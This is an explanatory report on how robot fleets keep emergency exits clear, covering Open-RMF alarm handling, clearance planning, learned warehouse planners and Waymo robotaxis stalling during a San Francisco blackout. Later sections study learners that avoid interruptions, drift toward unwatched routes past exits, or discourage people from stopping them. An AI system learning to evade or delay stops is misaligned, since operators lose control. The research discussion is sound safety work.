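After the all-clear, a MiR Fleet operator unticks the evacuated zones, and the robots wait at their positions for new missions. But Magazino's mode puts each robot into an error state that somebody has to resolve separately. If that took two minutes per robot, restarting forty robots after a false alarm would take 80 minutes of work, and someone who has done this once may hesitate to press the button the next time.

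### The trial at a Singapore library

The Tampines Regional Library in Singapore was an early test site for Open-RMF's alarm response. Government agencies and several companies connected robots, a lift and doors there for work such as scanning bookshelves and cleaning. RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022) lists a requirement that the system run with no active human monitoring, so a robot had to respond to a fire alarm without help.

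The team planned a final test with all the parts connected, consisting of 20 runs through lifts and doors, 5 trips to a wireless charger and 5 runs in which the fire alarm went off while a robot was travelling. In the alarm runs, the robot had to leave the main evacuation paths by itself and recover after the emergency. Five runs are enough to reveal a function that doesn't work at all, but would probably miss a fault that occurs once in fifty alarms.

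In a simulation of the library, a robot driving along its usual lanes went to the nearest safe waypoint when the alarm sounded, but a robot in the middle of a shelf scan did not. As of December 2022, somebody had to cancel the scan by hand before Open-RMF would send the robot to a parking spot, probably because the robot's own program controlled its movements during the scan. In a library where nobody watches the robots, there might be no one to cancel the scan.

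The service lift received the alarm signal directly from the building rather than through Open-RMF. It left robot mode, went to the first floor and kept its doors open. Its controller then ignored all requests until somebody restarted it. This direct connection is a good design because the lift still responds if the server or internet connection fails.

Robots can't use the lift to get clear when the alarm sounds. The team had fitted controllers to doors on levels 2 to 6, so each of those levels needed its own safe parking spot. A robot already waiting for the lift would also need a route out of the lift lobby.

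Open-RMF ran in the cloud, and a server in the library sent it the lift's status every two seconds. A fleet manager that received the alarm only through such reports could get it up to two seconds late, plus the message's travel time.

Open-RMF has changed a lot since then, so the Tampines result doesn't show how current versions behave. According to ROS, the developers fixed how waiting robots respond to emergencies in April 2023 and made the software clean up properly after a pullover. In June 2024 they fixed a conflict between the pullover and the "finishing task", the job a robot does when its work is done, such as returning to its charger.

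In November 2024 the developers set the latest alarm message to be stored for programs that connect later, so an adapter that restarts during a fire can still receive it. They also added a simple system for managing parking spots and an option to turn the automatic cancellation of actions on or off. A shelf scan is probably such an action, so this option may affect the problem from Tampines, but the log has no entry for a shelf-scan fix. Since May 2025 operators have been able to separate fire alarms by fleet.

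Several of these faults appeared only when a robot was in a particular state, such as waiting or starting its finishing task, so a demonstration of a robot driving down a corridor would not have revealed them.

### How much time a fleet has

A fleet clears an escape route in time if

signal delay + planning time + travel time < arrival time of the first evacuee,

with everything measured from the moment the alarm sounds. The travel time is that of the slowest robot on the route, because one robot can block a door. If robots must finish something before they can leave, that time goes on the left side as well.

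In a hypothetical building, the signal takes 2 seconds to reach the robots, planning takes 3 and the slowest robot drives for 12, a total of 17 seconds. The first person takes 8 seconds to react and 12 to walk 18 metres, so they reach the exit after 20 seconds.

| Case | Signal | Planning | Unfinished work | Travel | Total | Clear before 20 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot can leave at once | 2 s | 3 s | 0 s | 12 s | 17 s | Yes |
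| Robot finishes a 30-second task | 2 s | 3 s | 30 s | 12 s | 47 s | No |
| Robot lowers a shelf first | 2 s | 3 s | 3 s | 12 s | 20 s | No |
| A person starts the evacuation after a minute | 60 s | 3 s | 0 s | 12 s | 75 s | No |

The 30-second task makes the robot 27 seconds late, more than a faster computer or shorter route could recover. Lowering a shelf adds 3 seconds and uses up the whole margin. An engineer can restore that margin by having the robot lower the shelf while the planner is still working, which brings the total back to 17 seconds.

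The condition also sets a deadline for the clearable-state rule. With 20 seconds until the first arrival and 5 seconds needed for the signal and planning, every robot must be able to reach its bay in less than 15 seconds.

Each figure should be close to the worst case, not the average. If a signal usually takes 2 seconds but sometimes takes 6, a plan that allows only 2 would sometimes make the fleet late. Distance can add to the delay, and Mobile Industrial Robots' *Mir Fleet* gives this as the reason the server must be at the same location as the robots. In the Tampines arrangement, Open-RMF is in the cloud, so an operator would need to measure how long the alarm takes to travel out of the building and back.

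Robots cannot clear some exits fast enough. A worker who stands 3 metres from a fire door and leaves at once reaches it in 2 seconds, just as the robots receive the signal. At such a door, the operator has to keep robots out of the exit zone at all times.

### Why clearing is harder than stopping

Clearing an exit takes coordination because each robot needs a free place to go and may have to wait for another to move first. A robot that loses its radio signal may stop before it is out of the way. Stopping the fleet takes no coordination, since each robot brakes by itself, and losing the signal can stop a robot that missed the command.

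Suppose three robots stand one behind another in an aisle wide enough for only one. The only refuge bays are ahead of the first robot, and the third is in an exit zone at the back. The robots have to leave in order, so if the first doesn't respond to the alarm, the third stays in the exit zone even though nothing is wrong with it.

If each robot independently fails to respond to one alarm in a hundred, the third robot in line down the aisle gets out 97% of the time, and the tenth about 90%.

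The software that coordinates robots can also fail. Before the Tampines deployment, developers ran an overnight simulation in which four robots kept crossing the same junction. RMF@TRL reports that the test uncovered stability problems that led to deadlocks. The developers fixed several faults, including cases where responses reached the traffic scheduler in the wrong order. An alarm strains such software more than ordinary traffic does, because many robots change destination in the same second.

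MiR Fleet can share the positions and outlines of all its robots so that they avoid one another, but this function is off by default. Unless an operator switches it on, robots leaving a zone for nearby positions may meet in a narrow place and have to rely on their own sensors.

A failed clearance can leave a robot in a worse place than a freeze would have. Suppose a robot is waiting in a side aisle where nobody needs to pass. The alarm sends it across the main corridor to a bay, but halfway across it detects a person and stops, blocking a corridor that a freeze would have left open.

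For this reason, a robot that is out of everyone's way should normally stay where it is unless another robot needs to get past. In the earlier example with four exit zones, an average of only 0.2 robots are in one of them when the alarm sounds. More robots will be on the routes leading to the exits, but often only a small part of the fleet has to move.

### Live and stored clearance plans

A fleet manager can calculate a clearance plan when the alarm sounds, or it can have one ready.

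Live planning uses the robots' positions when the alarm sounds. The planner can avoid a pallet left in a bay or a robot broken down in an aisle, provided it has this information. But live planning takes 3 seconds in the example and depends on the most complicated software in the system. A software fault that has jammed the fleet may also stop the planner from clearing it.

The simplest stored plan is a set of arrows on the map. An engineer or a program draws an arrow from every place a robot can be to the next place on the way to a bay. When the alarm sounds, a small controller sends each robot along the arrows and lets one robot at a time through each junction. Since the arrows lead towards the bays and never form a loop, two robots that follow them can't meet head-on. This controller doesn't need to search for routes or handle orders, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than the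 planner.

The arrows only work if each area of the floor has enough bays for the robots in it. Suppose forty robots work in four areas with ten bays each. If thirteen robots are in one area when the alarm sounds, three of them have no bay, although bays elsewhere are empty. The planner can prevent this by keeping each area to ten robots or fewer during normal work.

The deadline may require an even lower limit. Suppose all ten robots in an area reach the bays through the same entrance, the first after 2 seconds and another every 2 seconds after that. Only seven will have arrived by the 15-second deadline. More bays wouldn't help, but a second entrance would allow all ten to park in time.

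A stored plan saves time during an alarm by restricting the fleet during normal work. That restriction might never matter in a hospital with six robots and plenty of alcoves, but it could reduce throughput every day in a crowded warehouse.

On a crowded floor, it is better to have a plan that the planner keeps up to date, as in the design based on the black-box Simplex architecture. When the alarm sounds, a simple controller can run the latest plan the checker approved. That plan fits the robots' actual positions, and nobody has to wait for a calculation.

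The difficulty is keeping all the robots on the same version of the plan. A robot that misses a radio update may drive through a place that the new plan assigns to another robot. Each plan can have a number, and the controller can delay a move until every robot affected by that move has confirmed the new plan. This adds radio traffic, and one robot with a bad connection can slow down the others.

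Any stored plan can also fail if the fire is next to the bays or if fire doors have closed across the route, as Timmins describes for hospital corridors. Stored routes shouldn't pass through fire doors or depend on lifts. If a site has bays on both sides of a building, its engineers can store a plan for each side and use the fire's location from the alarm panel to choose between them. An alarm module with a single input couldn't make that choice.

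For most sites, it is probably best to start with a stored plan and use live planning for corrections. In the invented building, skipping the 3 seconds of planning cuts the total from 17 seconds to 14. Even if the stored routes took 2 seconds longer to drive, the robots would be clear after 16 seconds. If a robot's route were blocked, the live planner could send a new plan for that robot, which the controller would accept only if it passed the checker's test.

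The clearance controller and every wireless access point it uses to reach the robots also need backup power in case the fire cuts the power. The Tampines team included backup power in the design work for its lift and door controllers.

### Robots that are dead, offline or loaded

A robot with a flat battery can't drive out of a doorway, so a person may have to move it. The other robots have to get clear without relying on it to move. Releasing the brakes helps only if they can be released without power and the robot is light enough to push. A robot on a ramp should keep its brakes on, because it could roll into people. For a loaded robot that weighs a tonne, the site may need a tool for moving it, or a second exit within reach.

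A broken robot can also block others through software. Open-RMF can group places so that only one robot may occupy the group at a time. When an operator takes a broken robot out of service, it keeps its claim to the group, and the others stay away until somebody releases the claim by hand, as a contributor explains in the forum thread *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF*. This prevents robots from piling up behind the broken one. But if the group includes the entrance to the refuge bays, the claim also keeps every other robot out of the bays during an evacuation, when there may be nobody at the dashboard to release it. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping such groups small and giving the bays more than one entrance.

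An offline robot can still drive, but it can't receive the alarm or report its position. In a 2020 guide, Mobile Industrial Robots says that its robots can do some tasks on a poor network, but that fleet missions and collision detection between robots won't work fully. A fleet manager should therefore treat the last known position of an offline robot as an obstacle, with a margin for how far it may have moved since.

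Each robot needs a rule for when its connection fails. Magazino's robots enter fire alarm mode on their own after several minutes without a network connection, then stand still with their brakes released. This helps if a robot lost its connection long before the alarm, but it comes too late if the fire cuts the network. In the invented building, for example, the first person reaches the exit after 20 seconds.

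A robot could instead follow a stored route to a bay when it loses contact. The fleet manager would have to reserve that route in advance so that other robots keep it free. Moving after losing contact also conflicts with the EU rule that remote-controlled mobile machines must stop when they lose their validation signal. Where that rule applies, the operator can only improve wireless coverage near the exits.

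If loaded robots finish a handling task before moving away, as Magazino's do, the operator has to include the time for the longest such task in the timing condition. Putting down a carton may take a few seconds, but unloading a whole rack may take a minute, so the software should let a robot that has begun to unload a rack stop after the current carton.

The load also affects where the robot can go. A bay that fits an empty robot may be too short for one pulling a linen cart, so engineers have to size the bays for the largest load or reserve some for it. Dropping the load and driving away works only if the load doesn't block the route. A shelf left in an exit zone is as much of an obstacle as the robot, and it can't move once the robot has gone.

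### When people are already in the corridor

Some robots will still be on an escape route when the first people arrive. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, Ning Zhou, Edmund Hunt and Nikolai Bode of the University of Bristol tested how people respond when this happens. The 56 participants played a computer game in which they had to leave a hotel after a fire alarm. The way out was through a corridor 30 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, with four robots in it.

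Half of the participants had a corridor with plain walls. The other half had a corridor with niches in the walls, each 80 centimetres deep and 60 centimetres wide, large enough for a robot. Every participant went through the corridor four times, and each time the robots behaved differently. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour one behaviour.

In the "Hide" runs, the robots pulled over to the wall, or into niches if there were any. In "LineEscape", they drove along the wall in the same direction as the person. In "Freeze", they stopped where they were. In "ShortestPath", they took the direct route out, down the middle of the corridor. Afterwards, participants ranked the four behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

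| Behaviour | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Hide | 1.29 |
| LineEscape | 2.25 |
| Freeze | 2.91 |
| ShortestPath | 3.55 |

Participants preferred Hide by a wide margin, with or without niches. They also preferred robots that froze to robots that left by the shortest route, so moving the robots isn't an improvement in itself. If the quickest paths to the bays ran down the middle of the corridor, a fleet manager that sent every robot along them could make people more anxious than one that stopped the robots where they were.

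Robots hiding in niches left people a minimum clearance of 1.66 metres on average, compared with 0.81 metres without niches. These figures come from the 54 participants whose movements the game recorded properly. People also reported feeling calmer when the robots used the niches. A robot 40 centimetres wide parked lengthwise along a plain wall narrows the 2.2-metre corridor to 1.8 metres, while a robot in a niche leaves the full width clear.

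When robots drove along the wall past empty niches, participants reported more delay than in the corridor without niches, although their recorded movements showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people expect a robot to use an obvious hiding place and feel hindered when it doesn't. This is plausible, but they didn't measure these expectations directly.

The robots in the game began to move only when the participant entered the corridor. The experiment therefore didn't test the better case, in which the robots receive the alarm early and are in their niches before anyone arrives. It also doesn't show how people would behave in a real fire, with smoke, noise and heavy machines that can hurt them. Nearly all the participants were students or other young adults aged 18 to 34. An older person with a walking frame might mind a robot beside the wall much more, for example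 if it blocked the handrail.

The most important limit is that each participant was alone. A robot that one person walks around easily can hold up a crowd. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* reviews research with mixed findings. Standing robots might cause a jam in a dense crowd, but the source for this is a physics study of an object moving through grains, which applies to people only by analogy.

Other studies suggest that some obstacles can help. In a 2022 study of a room with one exit, obstacles moving along the edge of the crowd eased jams. A 2020 study found that a row of obstacles in the middle of a corridor can separate people walking in opposite directions into lanes. On this evidence, LineEscape and even ShortestPath might do better in a crowd than they did in the game.

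This may not carry over to robot fleets. In an evacuation, most people walk the same way, so there is less need to separate them into lanes. An obstacle also has to keep moving to ease a jam, but the robots in the game stopped whenever a person came within 1.5 metres. In a corridor 2.2 metres wide, almost everyone who overtakes a robot comes that close, so in a steady stream of people LineEscape would soon turn into Freeze. If the robots were allowed to keep driving, they would be moving close to people at a time when someone may trip.

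A late robot should use the time before the crowd reaches it to get to the nearest niche or wall, even if its assigned bay is further along the corridor. If it drives at 1 metre per second and the first people are 6 seconds away, it can reach a niche 4 metres ahead but not a bay 15 metres ahead. The scanner may slow the robot as people approach, so the controller should allow for this when estimating travel time and choose the wall if the niche is too far.

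## Learned planners and what emergency stops teach them

A learned planner gets its routes from a model, usually a neural network, trained on recorded data or by trial and error. An engineer can stop a search-based planner from routing robots through an exit zone by deleting the zone from its map. But a neural network's behaviour near an exit depends on millions of numbers, and an engineer can't identify which ones keep the door clear.

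In imitation learning, the computer adjusts the network until its actions match recorded movements. In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries actions and receives a numerical reward, such as one point per delivery. Over many attempts, it increasingly favours the actions that lead to the most reward.

A network trained by imitation copies the old planner's behaviour near exits, good or bad. If the recorded robots queued in front of a fire door, the robots it controls will tend to queue there too. If a hard constraint kept the recorded robots out of an exit zone, the network learns to avoid the zone but isn't bound by the constraint. It gives each possible action a probability, and the probability of entering the zone may be small but not zero. If that probability is 0.1% each time a robot passes, and the software picks actions at random according to these probabilities,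 then with 600 passes an hour a robot will enter the zone about once every 100 minutes. If builders later move the door, the network will keep avoiding the old spot.

Reinforcement learning can discover routes that no earlier planner used. These routes can improve throughput, but they also make past traffic a poor guide to where robots will stand.

In some planners, a learned network picks out promising moves and a search program builds the routes. *DeepFleet* describes this combination of learning and search as an increasingly powerful tool in multi-agent path finding. Such planners are also easier to make safe near exits, because the search program can't plan a route through exit zones that are left off its map, whatever moves the network picks out.

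### Learned planners in real fleets

Amazon has published the most about a learned model for a large working fleet. Its DeepFleet models learn to imitate robot movements recorded in its warehouses. The most accurate of the four designs handles one robot at a time. It uses data on that robot, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest places on the floor and the 100 nearest objects to predict whether the robot will drive, turn, load, unload or wait. It trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data.

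In the simulated forecasts, the network relies on a separate program to prevent collisions. The program reserves the places each robot needs for its next move, and a robot waits if another has already reserved one of them. *DeepFleet* doesn't list emergency exits among the features of places on the floor. It says that engineers could add no-go zones to one of the other designs, but only as information for the network, which could still predict a move into the zone.

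Amazon Robotics tested the models' 60-second forecasts on seven days of traffic from seven floors left out of the training data. The best model's predictions of robot positions were off by 8.7 metres on average, even after the researchers corrected for differences in timing. Its error for the share of time robots lose to congestion was only 3.4%. A forecast like this can show that an aisle is about to fill up, but not whether a robot will be standing in a 2-metre exit zone a minute from now.

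It is less clear how far the models direct real robots. The company's 2025 announcement said DeepFleet would coordinate the fleet's movements and improve travel time by 10%. An article on Amazon's research site says it "can already help assign tasks" and route robots around congestion, making the fleet 10% more efficient. But the same article says the models will initially predict congestion, and that assigning robots to tasks is a longer-term goal. *DeepFleet* describes the applications as still in development. The forecasts most likely advise an existing planner. Amazon doesn't explain how it measured the 10%.

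Amazon also says it uses forecasts because simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and the fleet already uses all the available computation time to improve its plans. A test for clearable states would have to use some of that time.

In June 2026 Amazon showed a new version of its Proteus robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and would leave more decisions to the model. An Amazon executive said that the robot works out "the priority, the route, the timing", according to Davey, in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push*. The new version is due in Europe in the first half of 2027. The current one works at 25 American sites and only in dock areas. Staff could tell the new robot to leave a cart by a fire door, so the exit rules would have to apply to spoken orders as well.

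### A limit on the average

One way to include exits in reinforcement learning is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost. Let r be the reward in each time step, c the cost and d the limit. Over T steps, the learner has to find the behaviour that solves

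maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, the average over everything that could happen. For a fleet, r could be the number of deliveries and c the number of seconds a robot occupies an exit zone. If a robot may occupy the zone at most 1% of the time, d is 36 seconds an hour.

A common training method turns the constraint into an adjustable soft penalty. The program subtracts λ × c from the reward, raising λ when the average of c is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. Setting the penalty therefore takes less guesswork. In the forty-robot warehouse, a fixed penalty of 20 seconds stopped working when the detour became congested, whereas λ would rise until the average came back down.

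The constraint doesn't reward the learner for staying below the limit, though. Each crossing in that warehouse takes up the exit zone for 3 seconds, so a limit of 36 seconds an hour allows 12 crossings. Each saves 12 seconds compared with an empty detour. The best solution under the constraint therefore puts a robot in front of the exit 12 times an hour, which raises throughput from 571.4 to 572 trips an hour.

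The limit also doesn't control how the 36 seconds are spread. The table shows three patterns with the same average. In each, an alarm comes at a random moment and the first person reaches the exit 20 seconds later. After the alarm, a robot already in the zone finishes its stay and the others keep out.

| Time in the exit zone | Chance that the exit is still blocked after 20 s |
|---|---|
| Twelve crossings of 3 s every hour | 0 |
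| One stay of 36 s every hour | 0.44% |
| One stay of 6 minutes every ten hours | 0.94% |

The timing of alarms may also be correlated with the robots' behaviour. Suppose a warehouse runs for 4,000 hours a year and has one 10-minute evacuation. A robot could block the exit for the whole evacuation and, if no robot entered the zone at any other time, the average would be 0.004%, far below the 1% limit.

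An engineer can set a separate limit on the average time robots spend in the exit zone during alarms, and can set it to zero. In theory, this is as strict as a hard constraint, because time in the zone can't be negative and so the average is zero only if robots never enter. But the training program can only estimate the average from a limited number of simulated hours. If no robot enters the zone in 1,000 independent simulated hours, the true rate could still be as high as one entry in about 330 hours, at 95% confidence. The simulation also has to include alarms, or the learner gets no experience of them.

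### Shields for several robots

A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions before a robot can carry them out. It resembles the checker used in runtime assurance, but it also works during training, so the learner can experiment without driving into an exit zone.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the method with a single learner in small grid worlds. In one, the learner has to reach a goal on a slippery floor without sliding into lava. The software calculates the lowest possible probability of ending up in the lava, and the shield uses this to filter the learner's choices. In the other, an opponent tries to catch the learner, and the software assumes that the opponent always makes the most dangerous move. The shielded learner quickly learned to reach the goal and kept out of the opponent's way.

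Assuming the worst makes sense at an exit, because nobody can predict when people will come through the door. But on a busy floor, it could rule out nearly every move close to a person.

A shield can instead accept a small risk. Some designs allow an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the safest available action's risk, or at most a fixed amount above it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares new shields with one design of each kind and with the classical shield. It tests them on a learner that prefers safe choices, one that picks actions at random, and one that ignores safety, which is the closest of the three to a planner that only maximizes throughput. Such a planner may take the permitted risk at every step, so limiting the risk per step is not enough. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of blocking an exit, the risk of blocking one at least once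 over 1,000 independent steps is 63%.

With several robots, the shield has to check combinations of actions. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of an exit zone that has room for one. Either can enter if the other waits, but both can't enter at once. A central shield can easily check this for two robots, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, there are 25 combinations for two robots, about 9.8 million for ten and about 9 × 10²⁷ for forty.

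Researchers therefore divide the work. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is about shields for learners that each see only part of their surroundings. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the protection from separate parts linked by contracts. In the two-robot example, a contract could be that b never enters the zone while a is within two cells of it. The shield on b enforces this rule, so the shield on a can let its robot cross without checking what b is doing. However, b sometimes has to wait even when a is not going to cross.

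No one appears to have published results for a shield that keeps emergency exits clear in a fleet of hundreds of robots. Such a shield would also have to stay on after training. A learner that has never been able to send a robot into the exit zone has had no chance to learn that doing so is bad, so it may send one in if someone switches the shield off.

### How stops change what a robot learns

Stops also reduce rewards, because a robot that stands still delivers nothing, so a learner may come to treat a stop as a bad result of the route it chose. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average,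 so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

They describe an interruption with three elements: the rule for when it starts, such as a person pressing a button; what the robot does during it, such as standing still; and θ, the probability that the robot obeys once the rule applies. A learner is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 over time while it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

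Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, two standard methods move the estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′

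Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

Suppose a robot enters an aisle where driving on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 2. Entering the aisle earns no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The Q-learning target is always 9. The Sarsa target is 9 if the robot drives on but 1.8 if somebody stops it. If stops happen half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 5.4. A robot trained with Sarsa would then prefer another aisle worth 7, while one trained with Q-learning would still use the first.

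Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by calculating its target with an action the learner would have chosen without the interruption.

One of the conditions is that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, so θ must stay below 1 during training. That doesn't suit a real emergency stop, which has to work every time. One schedule in the proof sets θ at 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is positive and at most 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but doesn't eliminate it. An operator can use such a schedule in a simulator, where ignoring a stop hurts nobody, and make the robot obey every stop on the real floor.

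### Two robots and a watched aisle

When several robots are learning, a stop can also affect robots that nobody has stopped. Suppose robots a and b both travel between a shelf and a workstation, with a always in front. They can take the main aisle, which takes 50 seconds, or a back corridor, which takes 60 seconds and runs past an emergency exit. A worker watches the main aisle and stops robot a there for 60 seconds on one trip in four. Robot b can't overtake in the main aisle, so it must wait whenever a is stopped. Nobody watches the back corridor.

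| Route | Time without stops | Average time with stops |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 50 s | 65 s |
| Back corridor past the exit | 60 s | 60 s |

A robot that learns with Sarsa counts the delay from an emergency stop against the main aisle and switches to the back corridor. Q-learning prevents this by attributing the delay to standing still, an action the robot wouldn't have chosen.

Q-learning doesn't protect b in the same way. Nobody interrupted b, which chose to drive but made no progress. If b records only its own actions, it learns that driving in the main aisle takes 65 seconds on average, and it switches to the corridor that runs past the exit. The worker's stops have then moved b from a supervised aisle to an unsupervised exit, although the worker never pressed the button for b.

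In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues call a learner like b an independent learner. A joint-action learner keeps a separate estimate for each combination of its own and the other robots' actions. If b were a joint-action learner, it would have one estimate for "b drives while a drives" and another for "b drives while a stands still". More frequent stops would make b update the second estimate more often, but wouldn't change the value either estimate converges to.

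Dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions. The learners must keep trying every combination of actions in every state, even as θ rises to 1. Given the current estimates, state and action, the probabilities for the next estimate must also not depend on θ. The definition doesn't require the learners to find the best behaviour, because each learner's best behaviour depends on what the others do, and several learners may never settle.

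El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners using a rule such as Q-learning satisfy this definition if they explore enough. Independent learners don't, as a simple game shows. Two learners each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. The second currently prefers 1, and an interruption also forces it to play 1. When the first learner plays 0, it earns a point only if the second isn't interrupted and happens to try 0. If the second learner picks at random 20% of the time, the first earns a point in 10% of these rounds when there are no interruptions, but in only 1% when interruptions take effect 90% of the time. The first learner's estimate for playing 0 therefore depends on how often somebody interrupts its partner.

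Joint-action learning is impractical for a large fleet because the number of combinations grows as fast as it does for a central shield. It also solves only part of the problem for b, which must still predict, before choosing a route, whether a will drive on. If b bases that prediction on past trips, the stops influence its choice again. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the definition should then cover everything the choice depends on.

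Learners can also make people reluctant to stop them. In an example from the same paper, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car sometimes brakes, but not when the other car is close behind, because he fears a collision. The rear car therefore learns to follow too closely, since this keeps both cars moving fast. In a warehouse, a worker might hesitate to stop a robot when another one is right behind it carrying a tall shelf.

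There appear to be no reports of a warehouse fleet that has learned to avoid stops. But the shift to the back corridor doesn't require reinforcement learning. A search-based planner that updates its travel times from recent trips would also calculate a time of 65 seconds for the main aisle and send both robots past the exit.

### Removing interrupted steps

For independent learners, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose deleting every step in which somebody interrupted any robot and training on the rest. They prove that this satisfies their definition if each learner receives a signal after every step showing whether an interruption took place. In the example, b would ignore the trips on which the worker stopped a. The main aisle would take 50 seconds on the remaining trips, so b would keep using it.

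Both papers warn that deleting data can introduce its own bias. The worker in the example stops a at random. Suppose she instead presses the button whenever the aisle is crowded, which happens on one trip in four, and that a crowded trip would take 90 seconds even without a stop. The true average without stops is then 60 seconds, but the trips left in the record still average 50. The proof avoids this problem because, in its model, the chance of an interruption depends on the state and actions in a step, not on how the step turns out. A training program must not delete the step in which a robot hits someone just because a person stopped the robot immediately afterwards.

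On a large floor, the rule would also delete most of the data. If each robot is under a stop 1% of the time, independently of the others, a fleet of 40 keeps 67% of its steps and a fleet of 300 keeps 5%. Deleting only the steps in which a nearby robot had stopped would keep much more data, but the proof doesn't cover that, and a queue can spread the effect of a stop to robots across the building.

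The signal is easy to provide for a button press. The fleet manager can record the time of the press, and since training can take place later, it doesn't matter if the message arrives a few seconds late. Other interruptions leave no such record, as when a worker stands in front of a robot to stop it or pushes a cart into the aisle to slow it down. The software could treat every stop triggered by the safety scanner as an interruption, but then robots would learn nothing from driving into crowded places.

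The proofs also assume that the learner stores its estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may adapt too closely to the situations that follow interruptions. They suggest training more often on steps recorded long after the last interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a robot's behaviour directly, without such estimates, can easily be made safe. Operators can test whether stops affect what a planner learns by training it twice in simulation, once with stops and once without, and comparing how many trips pass each exit.

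An operator can also turn learning off once the robots are at work. Stops then can't change the planner until engineers next retrain it, and the engineers can compare the old and new routes before any robot uses the new ones.

### Indifference to stops and clear exits

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building systems that people can correct. Interruptibility requires only that a system not learn to avoid future interruptions, so a fleet can fully meet this requirement and still stop with robots blocking the doorways.

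Indifference to being stopped can even remove a reason to keep exits clear. A safely interruptible learner acts as if nobody will ever stop it again, so when it plans a 3-second crossing of an exit zone, it ignores the chance that a freeze will leave the robot there for 20 minutes. A learner that accounted for this chance might avoid the crossing if it were penalized for standing in the zone.

Deleting interrupted steps from the training record can hide time that robots spend blocking an exit. Suppose a fleet is limited to an average of 36 seconds an hour in the exit zone, and an emergency stop leaves a robot there for 20 minutes. If the training program deletes the steps recorded during the stop, the fleet may still appear to be within its limit. An engineer can avoid this by calculating time in the exit zone from the complete record and using the shortened record only to estimate the value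 of routes.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the robot the right reward. A reward that counts only deliveries is wrong for any building with emergency exits, and changing how the robot learns from stops doesn't correct the reward. The exit rules have to come from elsewhere, for example a shield that allows only clearable states.

They also point out that robots should prepare for some interruptions rather than be indifferent to them. A robot scheduled to be switched off at 2 a.m. every night should make sure the interruption does as little harm as possible, which they say may require a completely different solution. A fire alarm followed by a stop is similar, except that the robot may have only 15 seconds' notice. A learner could practise this in simulation, with a reward for reaching a refuge bay before the stop takes effect. Because that reward would depend on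 where the robot stops, it could also teach the robot to delay the stop, and engineers would have to check that it hadn't.

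## Robotaxis that block emergency crews

Driverless taxis are the best documented case of a robot fleet obstructing an emergency response. They stop on public streets, where firefighters write reports and bystanders film, while a warehouse operator can keep a blocked exit private. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which operates in San Francisco, Austin and other American cities.

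Robotaxis block emergency crews for different reasons. Some stopped because their software could not determine how to proceed. Others drove into an emergency scene or stopped in front of a fire station. The remedy depends on the cause, which Waymo has not made public for several of the best-known cases.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped before the junction, according to Fortune (2025). Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

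The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, described the response at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. Futurism reports that police officers had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections. They called the company or a tow truck, and sometimes moved the cars themselves. One city employee who phoned Waymo spent nearly an hour on hold. Carroll said emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

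Waymo gave its own explanation a few days after the blackout in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the street for a reply. The company had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

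### Why caution failed when many cars stopped at once

A single car that stops and waits for advice is usually a minor nuisance. The problem arises when many cars share one group of remote staff. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 20 remote employees, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request and can together answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request per hour, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, and waits are short.

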